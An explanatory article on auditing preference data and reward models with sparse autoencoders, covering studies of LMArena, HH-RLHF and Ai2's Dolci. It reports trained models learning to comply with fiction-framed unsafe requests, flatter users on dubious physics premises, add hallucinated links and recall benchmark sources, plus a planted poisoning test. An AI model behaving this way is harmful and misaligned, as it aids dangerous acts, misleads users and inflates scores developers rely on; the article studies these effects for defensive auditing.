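Movva and colleagues audited seven public datasets. In LMArena, visitors to a website write a prompt and vote between two models' answers. The Reddit data consists of comments compared by their upvotes. For PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators were asked to start conversations about values. HH-RLHF covers helpfulness and harmlessness, PKU-SafeRLHF concentrates on safety, and the Tulu 3 mixture was used to tune an earlier family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The table lists some of the features.

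| Dataset | Property of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs where it is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |
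| Tulu 3 | Fulfils requests that violate content guidelines | +10 | 15% |
| PRISM | Informs in several sentences instead of refusing or just acknowledging | +44 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose, not lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

The datasets conflict most sharply over refusal. In LMArena, refusing counts against a response more than any other property on the list, while annotators for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF prefer a refusal when the request is harmful. In the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model had correctly declined a toxic request and the other had often written unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer, so they were not only penalizing needless refusals of innocent questions. Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels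 of such pairs, which made a reward model safer. A developer who mixes these datasets trains on contradictory labels, and the usual training loss has no term for disagreement.

Each dataset has its own SAE, so similar descriptions in two datasets may not refer to the same thing. To compare the same properties across datasets, Movva and colleagues chose 12 descriptions and had GPT-5-mini mark them on 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Preferences still reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, and the informal tone that LMArena voters liked was the most disliked of the 12 properties in PRISM.

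The measurable preferences are informative even without the labels. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, but the response pairs they compared vary in different ways. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and vary in style, tone and whether they engage with a question about abortion or religion. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with "diverse values", which vary in content, such as luxury versus budget recommendations. A team that wants to learn about its annotators' values can check for this kind of variation before paying for labels.

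### How much of the signal the list captures

A good list of rewarded properties should predict the labels. Movva and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a random pair that $A$ won than to a random pair that $B$ won. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over five datasets, the SAE features reached 0.672, and a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B reached 0.766. On average, the features achieve about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, which is a large share given that only about four features are active per pair.

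Results vary widely around the average. On LMArena the features recover 93 percent of the reward model's improvement, but on HH-RLHF they recover only 30 percent, with an AUC of 0.587 against the reward model's 0.789. Most of that loss occurs before the SAE is applied, since a classifier that uses the full embeddings reaches only 0.647 on HH-RLHF. Letting the prompt and response embeddings interact raised this to 0.674, so part of what is missing depends on the prompt. An auditor of HH-RLHF should assume that a reward model can learn a good deal that is not on the list. Training a small reward model alongside the audit and reporting the gap takes little extra work.

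Some annotators of Community Alignment wrote down why they chose a response, and the SAE's input did not include these explanations. In 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 judged that 60.4 percent of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3 percent for four randomly chosen inactive features. This large difference supports the claim that the features concern things annotators noticed. The test doesn't check whether the coefficients have the right sign, because GPT-5 was told to ignore direction. For example, an explanation praising a discussion of sustainability would count as a match for a sustainability feature that lowers the win rate. The 33.3 percent match rate for random features also suggests that some feature descriptions are vague.

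Three machine-learning researchers who had not worked on the study also rated 47 of the strongest features. By the median rating, all 47 were clear and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. Movva and colleagues call this a "sniff test", and with only three raters it is little more than that. Repeating the audit of HH-RLHF with another random seed, and again with another embedding model, gave similar features, but the evidence for this is a handful of matched examples.

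### Testing a list fixed in advance

The older way to audit preferences is to choose properties, such as length, politeness or flattery, and measure whether each one predicts the label. Its advantages are that the definitions stay the same from one dataset to the next, and that a language model can mark a property that occurs in only a few hundred pairs, which an SAE with 32 features would probably miss. A company that already knew its model mentioned goblins could search the dataset for them.

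But a fixed list only covers properties the auditor already has in mind. Few auditors of HH-RLHF would have thought to test whether annotators prefer answers that don't mention robots, aliens or whether the speaker is human, a property that adds 10 points to win rate. The two approaches work well in sequence. An auditor can discover properties with an SAE, add others that matter for the product, then have a language model label fresh pairs for each property on the combined list. The comparison of 12 descriptions across datasets used much the same method.

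*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) finds properties with a language model instead of an SAE. The model reads individual preference pairs and proposes principles that would explain the choices. The method then groups similar principles and tests them with AI annotators. Movva and colleagues compared this method with their own, using ten properties from each method on each of five datasets. Of the 50 properties from their method, 43 significantly predicted the label, compared with 28 of the 50 from *Inverse Constitutional AI*. When they put all the properties in one regression, the counts were 34 and 21. The principles from *Inverse Constitutional AI* tended to be broad, such as answering directly with specifics, and on LMArena they included neither Markdown nor the preference for unsafe answers.

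The inventors of one of the two methods ran this comparison, and the results varied by dataset. On PKU-SafeRLHF, eight properties from *Inverse Constitutional AI* were significant in the joint regression, compared with four from the SAE. Each method kept finding properties the other missed, so running both is reasonable when the budget allows.

### Blind spots

If the two responses in each pair never differ on a property, that property cannot appear on the list, whatever annotators think of it. The Olmo 3 team deliberately limited the difference in length within many of Dolci's response pairs, so an audit of those pairs would reveal little about length. The seven audits also don't measure correctness. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively right answers, such as mathematics and code, because correctness might dominate the labels and text embeddings are unlikely to represent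 it. An auditor needs a separate check for correctness if a dataset has many such questions.

An SAE also tends to miss rare properties. It learns to reconstruct the differences between responses, so its few features capture large or common differences. Even the rarest feature on the published lists is active in about 1 percent of pairs. In a dataset the size of Dolci, that would be about 2,600 pairs, so a quirk that distinguishes the two responses in only 200 pairs would almost certainly not be listed.

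Opposite preferences can also cancel. If jokes gain 20 points on casual prompts and lose 20 on serious ones, and the two kinds are equally common, the measured effect is roughly zero. An audit must take the prompt into account to find such cases. Preferences can also cancel between annotators. In Community Alignment, prose instead of lists has the most negative coefficient, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent of annotators prefer prose.

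### Association and cause

Each property on the list is only associated with annotators' choices. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a property causes annotators to choose a response, and add that a model can learn it either way. An association is therefore a reasonable basis for predicting what training might do, but it isn't enough for deciding what to change.

In Community Alignment, for example, a response that emphasises sustainability loses 34 points, probably because the annotators disliked advice that had nothing to do with the question. One response urges a user who wants stylish outfits for a formal event to rent or buy second-hand, and another opens with the environmental impact of web hosting when a beginner asks for help building a website. Hostility to environmental concerns is a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators place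 themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to penalise sustainability, even in answers about home insulation, where it is relevant.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar define the quantity that an auditor would like to have. Let each response have a list of concepts $Z$, and let $Z_k$ be 1 if concept $k$ is present and 0 if not. The *average marginal component effect* is

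$$\mathrm{AMCE}_k = \int \mathbb{E}\big[\,L(Z_k = 1,\; Z'_k = 0,\; Z_{-k} = Z'_{-k} = z)\,\big]\; m(z)\, dz$$

Here $L$ is 1 if the response with the concept wins against the response without it, and 0 otherwise. $Z'$ describes the response without the concept, and $Z_{-k}$ stands for all the other concepts, which are the same in both responses. $m(z)$ is the weight given to each combination of the other concepts. An AMCE of 0.5 means the concept makes no difference.

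The change in win rate falls short of this because the regression controls only for length. Answers in LMArena come from different models, and a model that formats heavily may also be more accurate, so accuracy could account for some of Markdown's 19 points. Auditors can adjust for other properties, but only if they have measured them. For example, LMArena voters also marked down answers that avoided sexual content, by 14 points, which might have reflected the dislike of refusals. Movva and colleagues removed the 8.8 percent of pairs in which a response explicitly refused, and the effect did not change.

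Adjustment also becomes less reliable as properties become more correlated. Suppose the differences between paired responses on two properties follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that the share of pairs in which one response is ahead on one property and behind on the other is $\tfrac{1}{2} - \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. That is 50 percent when the correlation is zero, 30 percent at 0.6 and 14 percent at 0.9. Only these pairs force a choice between the two properties. An auditor can count the pairs in which the two differences have opposite signs, and should distrust both coefficients if there are few.

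Labellers can also create a misleading association. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who use a chatbot alongside everyone else. The experts ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon and like them. In the pooled data, jargon correlates with winning, though most users might prefer plain language if they saw the same answers. LMArena is open to this problem because its voters write their own prompts.

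Better data would settle more of these questions than better statistics. A developer can assign prompts at random to a representative group of annotators to break the link between what people ask and what they like. The developer can also generate pairs that differ in only one concept to isolate it. Annotators' written reasons for each choice help show which concepts to isolate, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking for them where the model's estimates of a response's properties are most uncertain. They also note that data from several sources can sometimes identify causes under weaker assumptions, which is another reason to compare datasets before mixing them.

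To run such an experiment for sustainability, an auditor would write the same outfit advice with and without a paragraph on second-hand clothes, write similar pairs for questions where the environment is relevant, and assign the pairs to annotators at random. If annotators prefer the version without the paragraph only where the paragraph is off-topic, they object to irrelevance, and the remedy is to add pairs in which sustainability is relevant and the answer that mentions it is preferred. The rewriting is difficult because an added paragraph also makes the answer longer. The other version therefore needs a paragraph of the same length on something equally off-topic.

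## How to find the prompts on which a trait is rewarded

A preference dataset should reward refusing dangerous requests and penalise refusing harmless ones, but an average over the whole dataset can't show whether it does. Suppose half the prompts are dangerous and half are harmless, and refusing adds 10 points to a response's win rate overall. The same average could come from an effect of +40 on dangerous prompts and −20 on harmless ones, which is roughly what a developer wants. It could also come from +10 on both, which would teach a model to refuse some harmless requests, or from −20 on dangerous prompts and +40 on harmless ones, which would be even worse.

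Averages are especially likely to hide such differences when the same two models write every pair, as in the delta-learning half of Dolci. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well one can guess the label in such data from a single property, such as the use of headings. For prompts of kind $D$, let $p_c$ be the share of the larger model's responses with the property and $p_r$ the share of the smaller model's. The best guess is then right with probability

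$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert\, p_c(D) - p_r(D) \,\rvert$$

If the larger model uses headings in 80 percent of its answers to mathematics prompts and the smaller one in 20 percent, headings alone identify the chosen answer 80 percent of the time. If the rates are reversed for coding prompts, and both kinds of prompt are equally common, headings do not predict the chosen answer across the whole dataset. But a policy's output depends on the prompt, so training can still teach it to use headings for mathematics and avoid them for code. Adding more pairs from the same two models does not prevent this, because the gap within each kind of prompt stays the same.

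Curci and colleagues also found that data from single pairs of models trained worse models. Tuning a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on responses from many models, ranked by a language-model judge, raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while tuning it on single-pair data lowered the average by 0.1 points. The single-pair data also lacked a judge, but adding more models without a judge recovered part of the difference for most of the models they tested.

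Bhalla and colleagues developed two procedures to look for such local effects. The *feature-first* procedure starts from a concept found in responses and searches for the parts of the dataset that reward or penalise it. The *prompt-first* procedure starts from a kind of prompt and searches for what distinguishes the chosen responses to it. Both use their SAE with about 65,000 features and produce hypotheses about what training will change.

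### Starting from a response concept

An SAE of this size can split one concept, such as refusal, into many narrow features. The feature-first procedure therefore begins by grouping features that tend to fire together. On texts used to train the SAE, Bhalla and colleagues recorded whether each feature fired on each sample, and computed the mutual information of every two features:

$$I(g,h) = H(g) + H(h) - H(g,h)$$

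Here $H(g)$ is the entropy of feature $g$, which measures how unpredictable it is. It equals $-P_1 \log P_1 - P_0 \log P_0$, where $P_1$ is the share of samples on which the feature fires and $P_0$ the share on which it does not. $H(g,h)$ is the same kind of sum over the four combined states of the two features. The result is zero if knowing whether one feature fires doesn't help predict whether the other does. They adjusted it for how variable each feature is, linked the top 1 percent of feature pairs, and ran an algorithm that finds densely linked groups. After they dropped groups with fewer than four features, 814 *feature clusters* remained.

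The next step sorts the preference pairs by subject. For pair $i$, let $c_{i,g}$ be the share of tokens in the chosen response on which feature $g$ fires, and $r_{i,g}$ the same share for the rejected response. The activity of feature cluster $R_m$ in that pair is

$$s_{i,m} = \sum_{g \in R_m} \big(c_{i,g} + r_{i,g}\big)$$

Each pair has a list of 814 activity values. Bhalla and colleagues set aside the 12,993 pairs with the least activity, because the lists for those pairs were too unstable to compare, and sorted the other 246,849 into 512 *data clusters* of pairs with similar lists. The clusters range from 28 to 2,025 pairs, with a median of 401. The clustering is based on what the two responses contain, so the clusters match kinds of prompt only approximately.

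The activity $s_{i,m}$ sums over both responses, so swapping the labels does not change it. For example, two pairs about graphic violence may each contain one response that refuses and one that complies, with the refusal chosen in the first pair and rejected in the second. Both pairs contain features for violence and refusal, so they can fall into the same data cluster, where the auditor can check which response the labels favour. Grouping pairs by the difference between chosen and rejected responses would put these two in separate clusters. Refusal would then win throughout one cluster and lose throughout the other, but only because the grouping used the labels. With clusters that ignore the labels, random labels would give an average difference near zero in every cluster.

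Labels enter with the *signed disparity*, which measures whether a feature cluster appears more in the chosen response or the rejected one:

$$u_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|R_m|} \sum_{g \in R_m} \Big( \mathbf{1}\{c_{i,g} > 0.01\} - \mathbf{1}\{r_{i,g} > 0.01\} \Big)$$

Each $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the feature fires on more than 1 percent of the response's tokens, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a refusal cluster has 20 features, of which seven pass this threshold in the chosen response and five in the rejected one. The disparity is then (7 − 5)/20, or 0.10. Disparities can range from −1 to 1.

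The threshold excludes features that fire on only one stray token of a long response, and dividing by the number of features makes large and small clusters comparable. But the measure ignores how strongly a response expresses a concept. If the chosen answer contains five times as much bold text as the rejected one, the features for bold text might still pass the threshold in both, and the disparity would be zero. Bhalla and colleagues also compute a version without a threshold to examine individual pairs, but do not use it in their tests. An auditor who cares about the amount of formatting should check that version too.

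For each data cluster $B_k$ and feature cluster $R_m$, the procedure then compares the average disparity inside the data cluster with the average outside it:

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \bar{u}^{\text{in}}_{k,m} - \bar{u}^{\text{out}}_{k,m}$$

Comparing with the rest of the dataset removes effects that are the same everywhere. For example, if chosen responses are generally longer, many features will pass the threshold slightly more often in chosen responses, whatever the subject.

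### A worked case

Two statistics help in judging the size of a difference. The *Welch statistic* divides it by its standard error, the amount by which it would typically vary by chance. *Cohen's d* divides it by the standard deviation of individual pairs:

$$z = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{s_{\text{in}}^2/n_{\text{in}} + s_{\text{out}}^2/n_{\text{out}}}}, \qquad d = \frac{\Delta}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of pairs inside and outside the data cluster, $s_{\text{in}}$ and $s_{\text{out}}$ are the standard deviations of the disparity in each group, and $s_{\text{pooled}}$ combines these two standard deviations.

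For example, a data cluster of median size has 401 pairs inside and 246,448 outside. The average disparity for refusal features is 0.10 inside and 0.02 outside, and the standard deviation is 0.2 in both groups. The difference is 0.08, so $d$ is 0.08/0.2, or 0.4. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.04/401 + 0.04/246{,}448}$, or about 0.01, so $z$ is about 8.

A value of 8 is very unlikely to arise by chance if the pairs are independent, but the effect is moderate. For pairs inside the data cluster, an average of two more of the 20 refusal features pass the threshold in the chosen response than in the rejected one, compared with 0.4 more for pairs outside it. If disparities were normally distributed, a random pair from inside the data cluster would have a higher disparity than a random pair from outside only 61 percent of the time.

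The Welch statistic also depends heavily on the size of the cluster. A difference of 0.08 would give a $z$ of 2.1 in the smallest cluster and 18 in the largest, while $d$ would be 0.4 in both. In the largest cluster, even a difference of 0.02 would give a $z$ of 4.5. Ranking by $z$ therefore favours large clusters, including those with effects too small to matter.

The difference can be positive even when the labels disfavour a concept. If the average disparity for refusal were −0.02 inside the cluster and −0.10 outside, the difference would again be +0.08, although rejected responses would contain more refusal features than chosen ones both inside and outside. If a concept had a disparity of 0.10 in every data cluster, each difference would be zero, so a trait that the labels reward everywhere would not appear in the ranking. An auditor should therefore read the inside and outside averages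 alongside the difference, and list the overall averages separately.

### Starting from the prompt

An auditor might want to know whether the chosen responses to requests for harmless advice contain more refusals than the rejected ones. The prompt-first procedure answers questions like this directly, while the feature-first procedure addresses them only indirectly, because prompts with similar answers are not always similar prompts.

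The SAE processes the prompt and both responses separately. The procedure then scores each feature in each text by either its highest activation or the share of tokens on which it fires. This gives one table of feature scores for prompts and another of the differences in scores between chosen and rejected responses. Bhalla and colleagues dropped features active in fewer than 200 examples and response features that hardly differed between the two responses.

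The procedure then groups the features in each table, using a sample of 30,000 examples. It groups prompt features that tend to fire on the same prompts, and response features whose differences rise and fall together from pair to pair. For example, a prompt cluster might contain features that fire on requests for taboo fiction, and a response cluster might contain features typical of refusals. Unlike the feature clusters described earlier, these response clusters depend on the labels, but the labels do not affect which pairs the procedure selects for a prompt cluster.

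Every prompt receives a score for each prompt cluster, either the share of the cluster's features that fire on it or their average activation. The pairs with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, form the inside group $S(k)$, and all others form the outside group. For each response cluster $R_m$, the response score is the average standardised difference between the chosen and rejected responses:

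$$\text{score}_i(R_m) = \underset{g \in R_m}{\text{mean}} \left[ \frac{D_g(i) - \mu_g}{\sigma_g} \right]$$

where $D_g(i)$ is feature $g$'s value in the chosen response of pair $i$ minus its value in the rejected one, and $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$ are the mean and standard deviation of that difference across the dataset. The inside-minus-outside difference, $z$ and $d$ then follow as before. The two procedures score responses on different scales, so a difference of 0.08 from one cannot be compared with 0.08 from the other, though $d$ is on a common scale.

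Selecting only the highest-scoring prompts keeps a narrow effect from being diluted by prompts that barely match the description, but the result might apply only to the clearest cases. An auditor who finds that the labels favour refusal on the 300 prompts that most resemble harmless medical questions should check mid-scoring prompts before concluding that the effect applies to medical questions in general.

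Bhalla and colleagues suggest using the procedures together. A suspicious result from the feature-first procedure identifies some preference pairs, and the prompt-first procedure can show what kind of prompt is responsible. An interactive viewer displays both sets of results with example pairs, and a language model writes a title and description for each cluster. For a data cluster, it writes these from 30 prompts near the cluster's centre and 20 random ones. The statistics don't use these descriptions, so a wrong one can mislead a reader without changing the ranking.

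### How many results arise by chance

With 512 data clusters and 814 feature clusters, the feature-first procedure makes 416,768 comparisons. Even if no concept were rewarded differently in any data cluster, about 21,000 of these would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance. A standard correction for this many tests requires $|z|$ above about 5.3, which the worked case would pass with a $z$ of 8.

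The Welch statistic assumes that pairs are independent, which Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge may not hold when pairs share topics, templates or sources. Suppose the 401 pairs in the worked case came from only 40 templates, and pairs from the same template were nearly identical. The cluster would then contain about as much information as 40 independent pairs, and $z$ would fall from 8 to about 2.5.

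Bhalla and colleagues therefore added a split-half check. They divided the dataset into odd and even rows, computed the difference in each half, and kept a result only if both differences had the same sign. This is a weak test on its own. Without a real effect, the difference in each half is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the signs agree half the time. If none of the 416,768 comparisons had a real effect, about 208,000 would still pass.

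Two further filters have little effect on this. One requires at least ten features in a feature cluster, which removes some of the comparisons. The other requires at least 25 pairs in a data cluster, which removes none because the smallest data cluster in this run has 28.

Most of the protection comes from the ranking. By default, the viewer sorts results by the smaller of the two half-effects:

$$\Delta^{\min}_{k,m} = \min\big(\lvert\Delta^{A}_{k,m}\rvert,\; \lvert\Delta^{B}_{k,m}\rvert\big)$$

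where $A$ and $B$ are the two halves. A result ranks high only if the effect is large in both. In the worked case, each half has about 200 pairs inside the data cluster, and the smaller half-effect would typically be about 0.07. If all data clusters were of median size with a standard deviation of 0.2, chance alone would produce about five results above 0.04 with matching signs among all 416,768 comparisons, and practically none above 0.07.

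This ranking works less well for small data clusters, where averages vary more. A data cluster of 28 pairs has 14 in each half. On the same assumptions, about seven of the 814 feature clusters would by chance have two half-effects of the same sign, both at least 0.08 in size. One data cluster this small could therefore put several false results above the real effect in the worked case. Requiring a high $z$ as well as a large half-effect would remove most of these false results.

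Splitting the data into odd and even rows also does little to guard against duplicates. If a template produced ten nearly identical pairs, some would probably fall in each half, and the halves would agree because they contain the same text. Splitting by template or source would be a better test. An auditor can also measure the noise by randomly swapping the chosen and rejected labels, with all pairs from one template swapped or left unchanged together, and repeating the ranking several times. The data clusters don't depend on the labels, so they stay the same. A result from the real labels is weak evidence if it is no larger than the top results from the random labels.

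Bhalla and colleagues' published description of the prompt-first procedure reports $d$ and $z$ but includes no split-half check. The procedure's results depend more on people reading the examples, and an auditor would benefit from adding the same checks to it.

### What was in Dolci

Bhalla and colleagues applied both procedures to Dolci with Llama-3.1-8B, then measured the resulting behaviours before and after DPO. With the feature-first procedure, they found that many pairs reward compliance with unsafe requests. They found the other four behaviours in the table with the prompt-first procedure.

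| Kind of prompt | Behaviour that increased after DPO | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | Complying instead of refusing | Standard safety benchmarks |
| Physics questions with dubious premises | Praising the user and accepting the premise | GPT-5.5 rated responses from 1 to 7 |
| Requests for questionable fan fiction | Writing the story | GPT-5.5 rated responses from 1 to 7 |
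| Requests for help on sensitive topics | Adding links | Number of links |
| Questions based on benchmark items | Naming the benchmark an item came from | Share of correct answers |

The unsafe requests often use fiction as an excuse. *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a prompt that asks the model to play a rogue AI finding a drug dealer in a world without ethics. The chosen response plays along and the rejected one refuses. After DPO, models also complied more with such requests outside the dataset. The SFT model refused to describe, for a thriller, how a character had illegally made a handgun fully automatic, but the DPO model tried to help.

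DPO made the model more sycophantic on pseudo-profound or meaningless questions about physics, which the SFT model had answered neutrally. Goodfire had expected a general increase in sycophancy, but its tests showed roughly no change. A broad test was unlikely to detect the increase on physics questions because the SFT model already scored high on general sycophancy tests, and Bhalla and colleagues found little other data in Dolci that clearly rewarded sycophancy.

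A concept's description can make it seem better than it is. Nearly all the links added to answers about sensitive topics were hallucinated when Bhalla and colleagues checked them by hand, even though "adding links" sounds helpful. The SAE features represent the presence of links, and the procedure doesn't test whether the linked pages exist. The benchmark result matters because a model that has learned details of a test may score higher on it without becoming more capable, and developers could mistake the higher score for progress.

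The strangest cluster consists of requests for fan fiction in which characters pass gas while relaxing in a pond and the smell kills nearby fish. According to Goodfire, the chosen responses describe this in vivid detail, while the rejected ones politely decline to write it. Few people would have listed this as a property to check, and an SAE with 32 features, like the one Movva and colleagues used, would probably have missed it too. Bhalla and colleagues say such clusters often make up only about 0.1 percent of the data, or about 260 pairs in Dolci.

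However, the habit may not come only from preference pairs. Bhalla and colleagues adapted their method to data without pairs and found a much larger cluster of questionable fan fiction in the Olmo SFT data, so DPO might have strengthened a habit the model had already learned.

The way developers made the pairs could explain some of these results. If Qwen3-0.6B tends to decline odd requests and Qwen3-32B tends to fulfil them, the labels on the delta-learning pairs will reward compliance even though no one judged it better. An auditor can test this by checking which models wrote the responses in a cluster. If most come from the two Qwen models, relabelling those pairs or having other models write new responses might fix the problem.

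### How well the predictions held up

To test the hypotheses more broadly, Bhalla and colleagues sampled responses from the SFT and DPO models, computed SAE features for both, and compared the changes between the two models with those predicted from the preference data. The predictions accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the measured changes for the feature-first procedure ($R^2 = 0.9$) and 58 percent for the prompt-first procedure ($R^2 = 0.58$). They attribute the lower figure to the fact that many prompt clusters are rare and may have too little data to change the model noticeably.

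The two figures also seem to measure different things. The feature-first plot compares clusters of response features, so its $R^2$ of 0.9 appears to show mainly that concepts favoured across the dataset become more common after training. The prompt-first plot compares pairs of prompt and response clusters, which is a harder test and closer to the question of where a trait is rewarded. Goodfire's post quotes only the 0.9, although most of its case studies come from the prompt-first procedure. The company sells a platform that includes these methods, which is a reason to consider both figures.

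Both tests used prompts from Dolci. DPO raises the probability of the chosen responses to those prompts relative to the rejected ones, so some agreement is expected. The result shows that the procedures can predict the change on prompts like those in training, but not that they can predict how the model will respond to new users. Bhalla and colleagues tested some of the behaviours in the table on new prompts or outside benchmarks, which gives better evidence of that. But they tested only a handful, picked because they were interesting or egregious, so the tests don't show how many of the other predictions would hold.

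The prediction and the measurement also use the same kind of SAE features. If the SAE misses a change in behaviour, the change will be absent from both, and $R^2$ will not fall. A second test with ordinary classifiers or human readers would help reveal such omissions.

Another check is to measure properties that training should not change. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026), an audit of how post-training alters whom fact-checking models believe, found that training could shift a model's reaction to a favourite-colour emoji in a speaker's profile by as much as its reaction to the speaker's job. Three apparent findings from earlier stages of the project also failed further tests. The paper recommends comparing effects with the drift on several irrelevant attributes, fixing the analysis before seeing the data, and confirming exploratory patterns on new items. For Dolci, this would mean choosing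 some clusters with a predicted change near zero, writing tests for them before training, and reporting the results next to those for physics or links.

Planting a behaviour in the training data provides a test with a known answer. Goodfire says that its procedure identified the goblin habit after researchers had planted it. But the poisoned pairs numbered 13,680, about 5 percent of the preference data and roughly fifty times as many as in a typical rare cluster. Goodfire's post does not give the habit's rank among the results. Planting several behaviours in 250 pairs each would be a much better test of whether the procedure reliably finds rare ones.

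The procedures of Bhalla and colleagues should also be tested for false alarms, and the design used in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) could provide a test. A language model acting as auditor reads a fine-tuning dataset and predicts what surprising change, if any, training on it will cause. The auditor is told that some datasets may have no notable effect. Judges can then compare its predictions with the trained model's responses, and give half credit for identifying the general area or the mechanism. Running the procedures on such a collection of datasets would show how often they report a problem where there is none.

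No independent team appears to have published a replication of the Dolci audit since June 2026. Ai2 (2026), the institute that created Dolci, accepted the findings in September, including the effect on harmful requests and the fish stories. This suggests that the dataset's makers see no obvious mistake, but Ai2 reported no new experiment. Another team could repeat the audit, since Dolci, the Olmo checkpoints and the training recipes are all public.

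That team would have to choose between the two conflicting descriptions of the SAE, which differ in the layer and the training texts. Both list LMSys conversations, but the main text combines these with FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and the appendix combines them with the Pile, an older mixture of texts. A different layer or mixture would probably change the 814 feature clusters and therefore the list of results, as well as the SAE's accuracy, because the clusters come from how features fire together on the training texts. Repeating the audit with both versions would show which findings depend on the choice.

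Some traits may not be concentrated in any one data cluster. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Goodfire, discusses sycophancy that comes from the aggregate structure of preference data and not from any single example. If thousands of ordinary pairs each favour agreement very slightly, there may be no cluster that differs much from the rest, and reading individual pairs may reveal nothing odd. The overall average disparity might still show the trait if the SAE has features for it. Otherwise an auditor has to look for the trait in the trained model.

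## How to check what a trained reward model or policy picked up

An audit of preference data only predicts what training will do. Training may ignore some patterns in the data and exaggerate others, and a developer who downloads a finished reward model may never see the preference pairs used to train it. An auditor therefore also has to examine the trained models to learn which concepts raise a reward model's score and which ones a policy relies on. If the policy has picked up an unwanted behavior, the auditor will want to know which training examples caused it.

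### Changing one concept and scoring again

The simplest test of a reward model needs only its scores. Take a response with bold text, have a language model rewrite it without the bold text, and score both versions. The difficulty is that the rewriter usually changes other things too, such as clumsy grammar. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. The second rewrite puts the concept back, and the test compares the two rewrites:

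$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x, y'') - r(x, y')\,\big]$$

Here $y'$ is the rewrite without the concept and $y''$ is the rewrite of $y'$ with the concept restored. Suppose the original bold answer scores 4.0, the plain rewrite 4.5 and the second, bold rewrite 5.0. Comparing the original with the plain rewrite suggests that bold text lowers the score by half a point. Comparing the two rewrites suggests that it raises the score by half a point, which would mean the better grammar added a full point. The side effects of rewriting cancel only if they are about the same in both rewrites, so an auditor should read a sample of the rewrites.

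*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) regresses a reward model's scores on features of the responses. This doesn't require rewriting the responses, but if features are correlated, the regression can attribute one feature's effect to another, as can also happen in an audit of labels.

### Reading the features inside a reward model

With an SAE, an auditor need not choose the concepts in advance. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one into a reward model called SARM. They cut a Llama-3 model in half, put an SAE at the cut and made the reward a weighted sum of its features:

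$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the last token of the response, and $w_i$ is a weight the model learns from ordinary preference pairs. In the version made from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the SAE has about 65,000 features, but at most 192 are active at once, so an auditor can split any score into at most 192 terms.

GPT-4o described the features. A feature for calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080, and one for harmful advice has a weight of −0.00088. A feature's contribution also depends on how strongly it activates, so the weight alone doesn't show how much the feature matters.

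The descriptions need checking too. GPT-4o linked one positively weighted feature to "ethical considerations", but the feature also activates on a stock closing line that invites further questions. The reward might favour ethical answers, polite endings or both. Scoring the same answers with and without the closing line would help to show which.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an auditor can change the reward by editing a weight. They multiplied the weight of the feature most closely linked to safe responses by a constant. Scores for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while scores for all other responses hardly moved. Increasing a weight in a weighted sum always changes the score wherever the feature is active, so the useful finding is that this feature is active mainly in the safe responses. They measured shifts in scores, which don't show whether the edited model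 ranks responses better.

The visible weights did not make the model less accurate. The largest SARM, with 4.3 billion parameters, reached 73.6 on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model scores good answers above worse ones. A conventional 7.5-billion-parameter model trained on an earlier or similar Skywork dataset reached 71.8.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained SAE with a random layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, so the learned features seem to help. But training changed the layers below the frozen SAE, so a feature may no longer respond to quite the same thing as when the SAE learned it. GPT-4o wrote the feature descriptions from the finished model, which reduces this risk.

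SARM requires a new reward model. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, read one that already exists. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the activations of reward models that had learned from about 102,000 safety-related pairs. For each feature, they added up its activations over all chosen responses ($h_i^+$) and all rejected ones ($h_i^-$), and computed

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

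where $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features. This constant keeps rare features from ranking high by accident. If $C$ is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.40, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores only 0.02.

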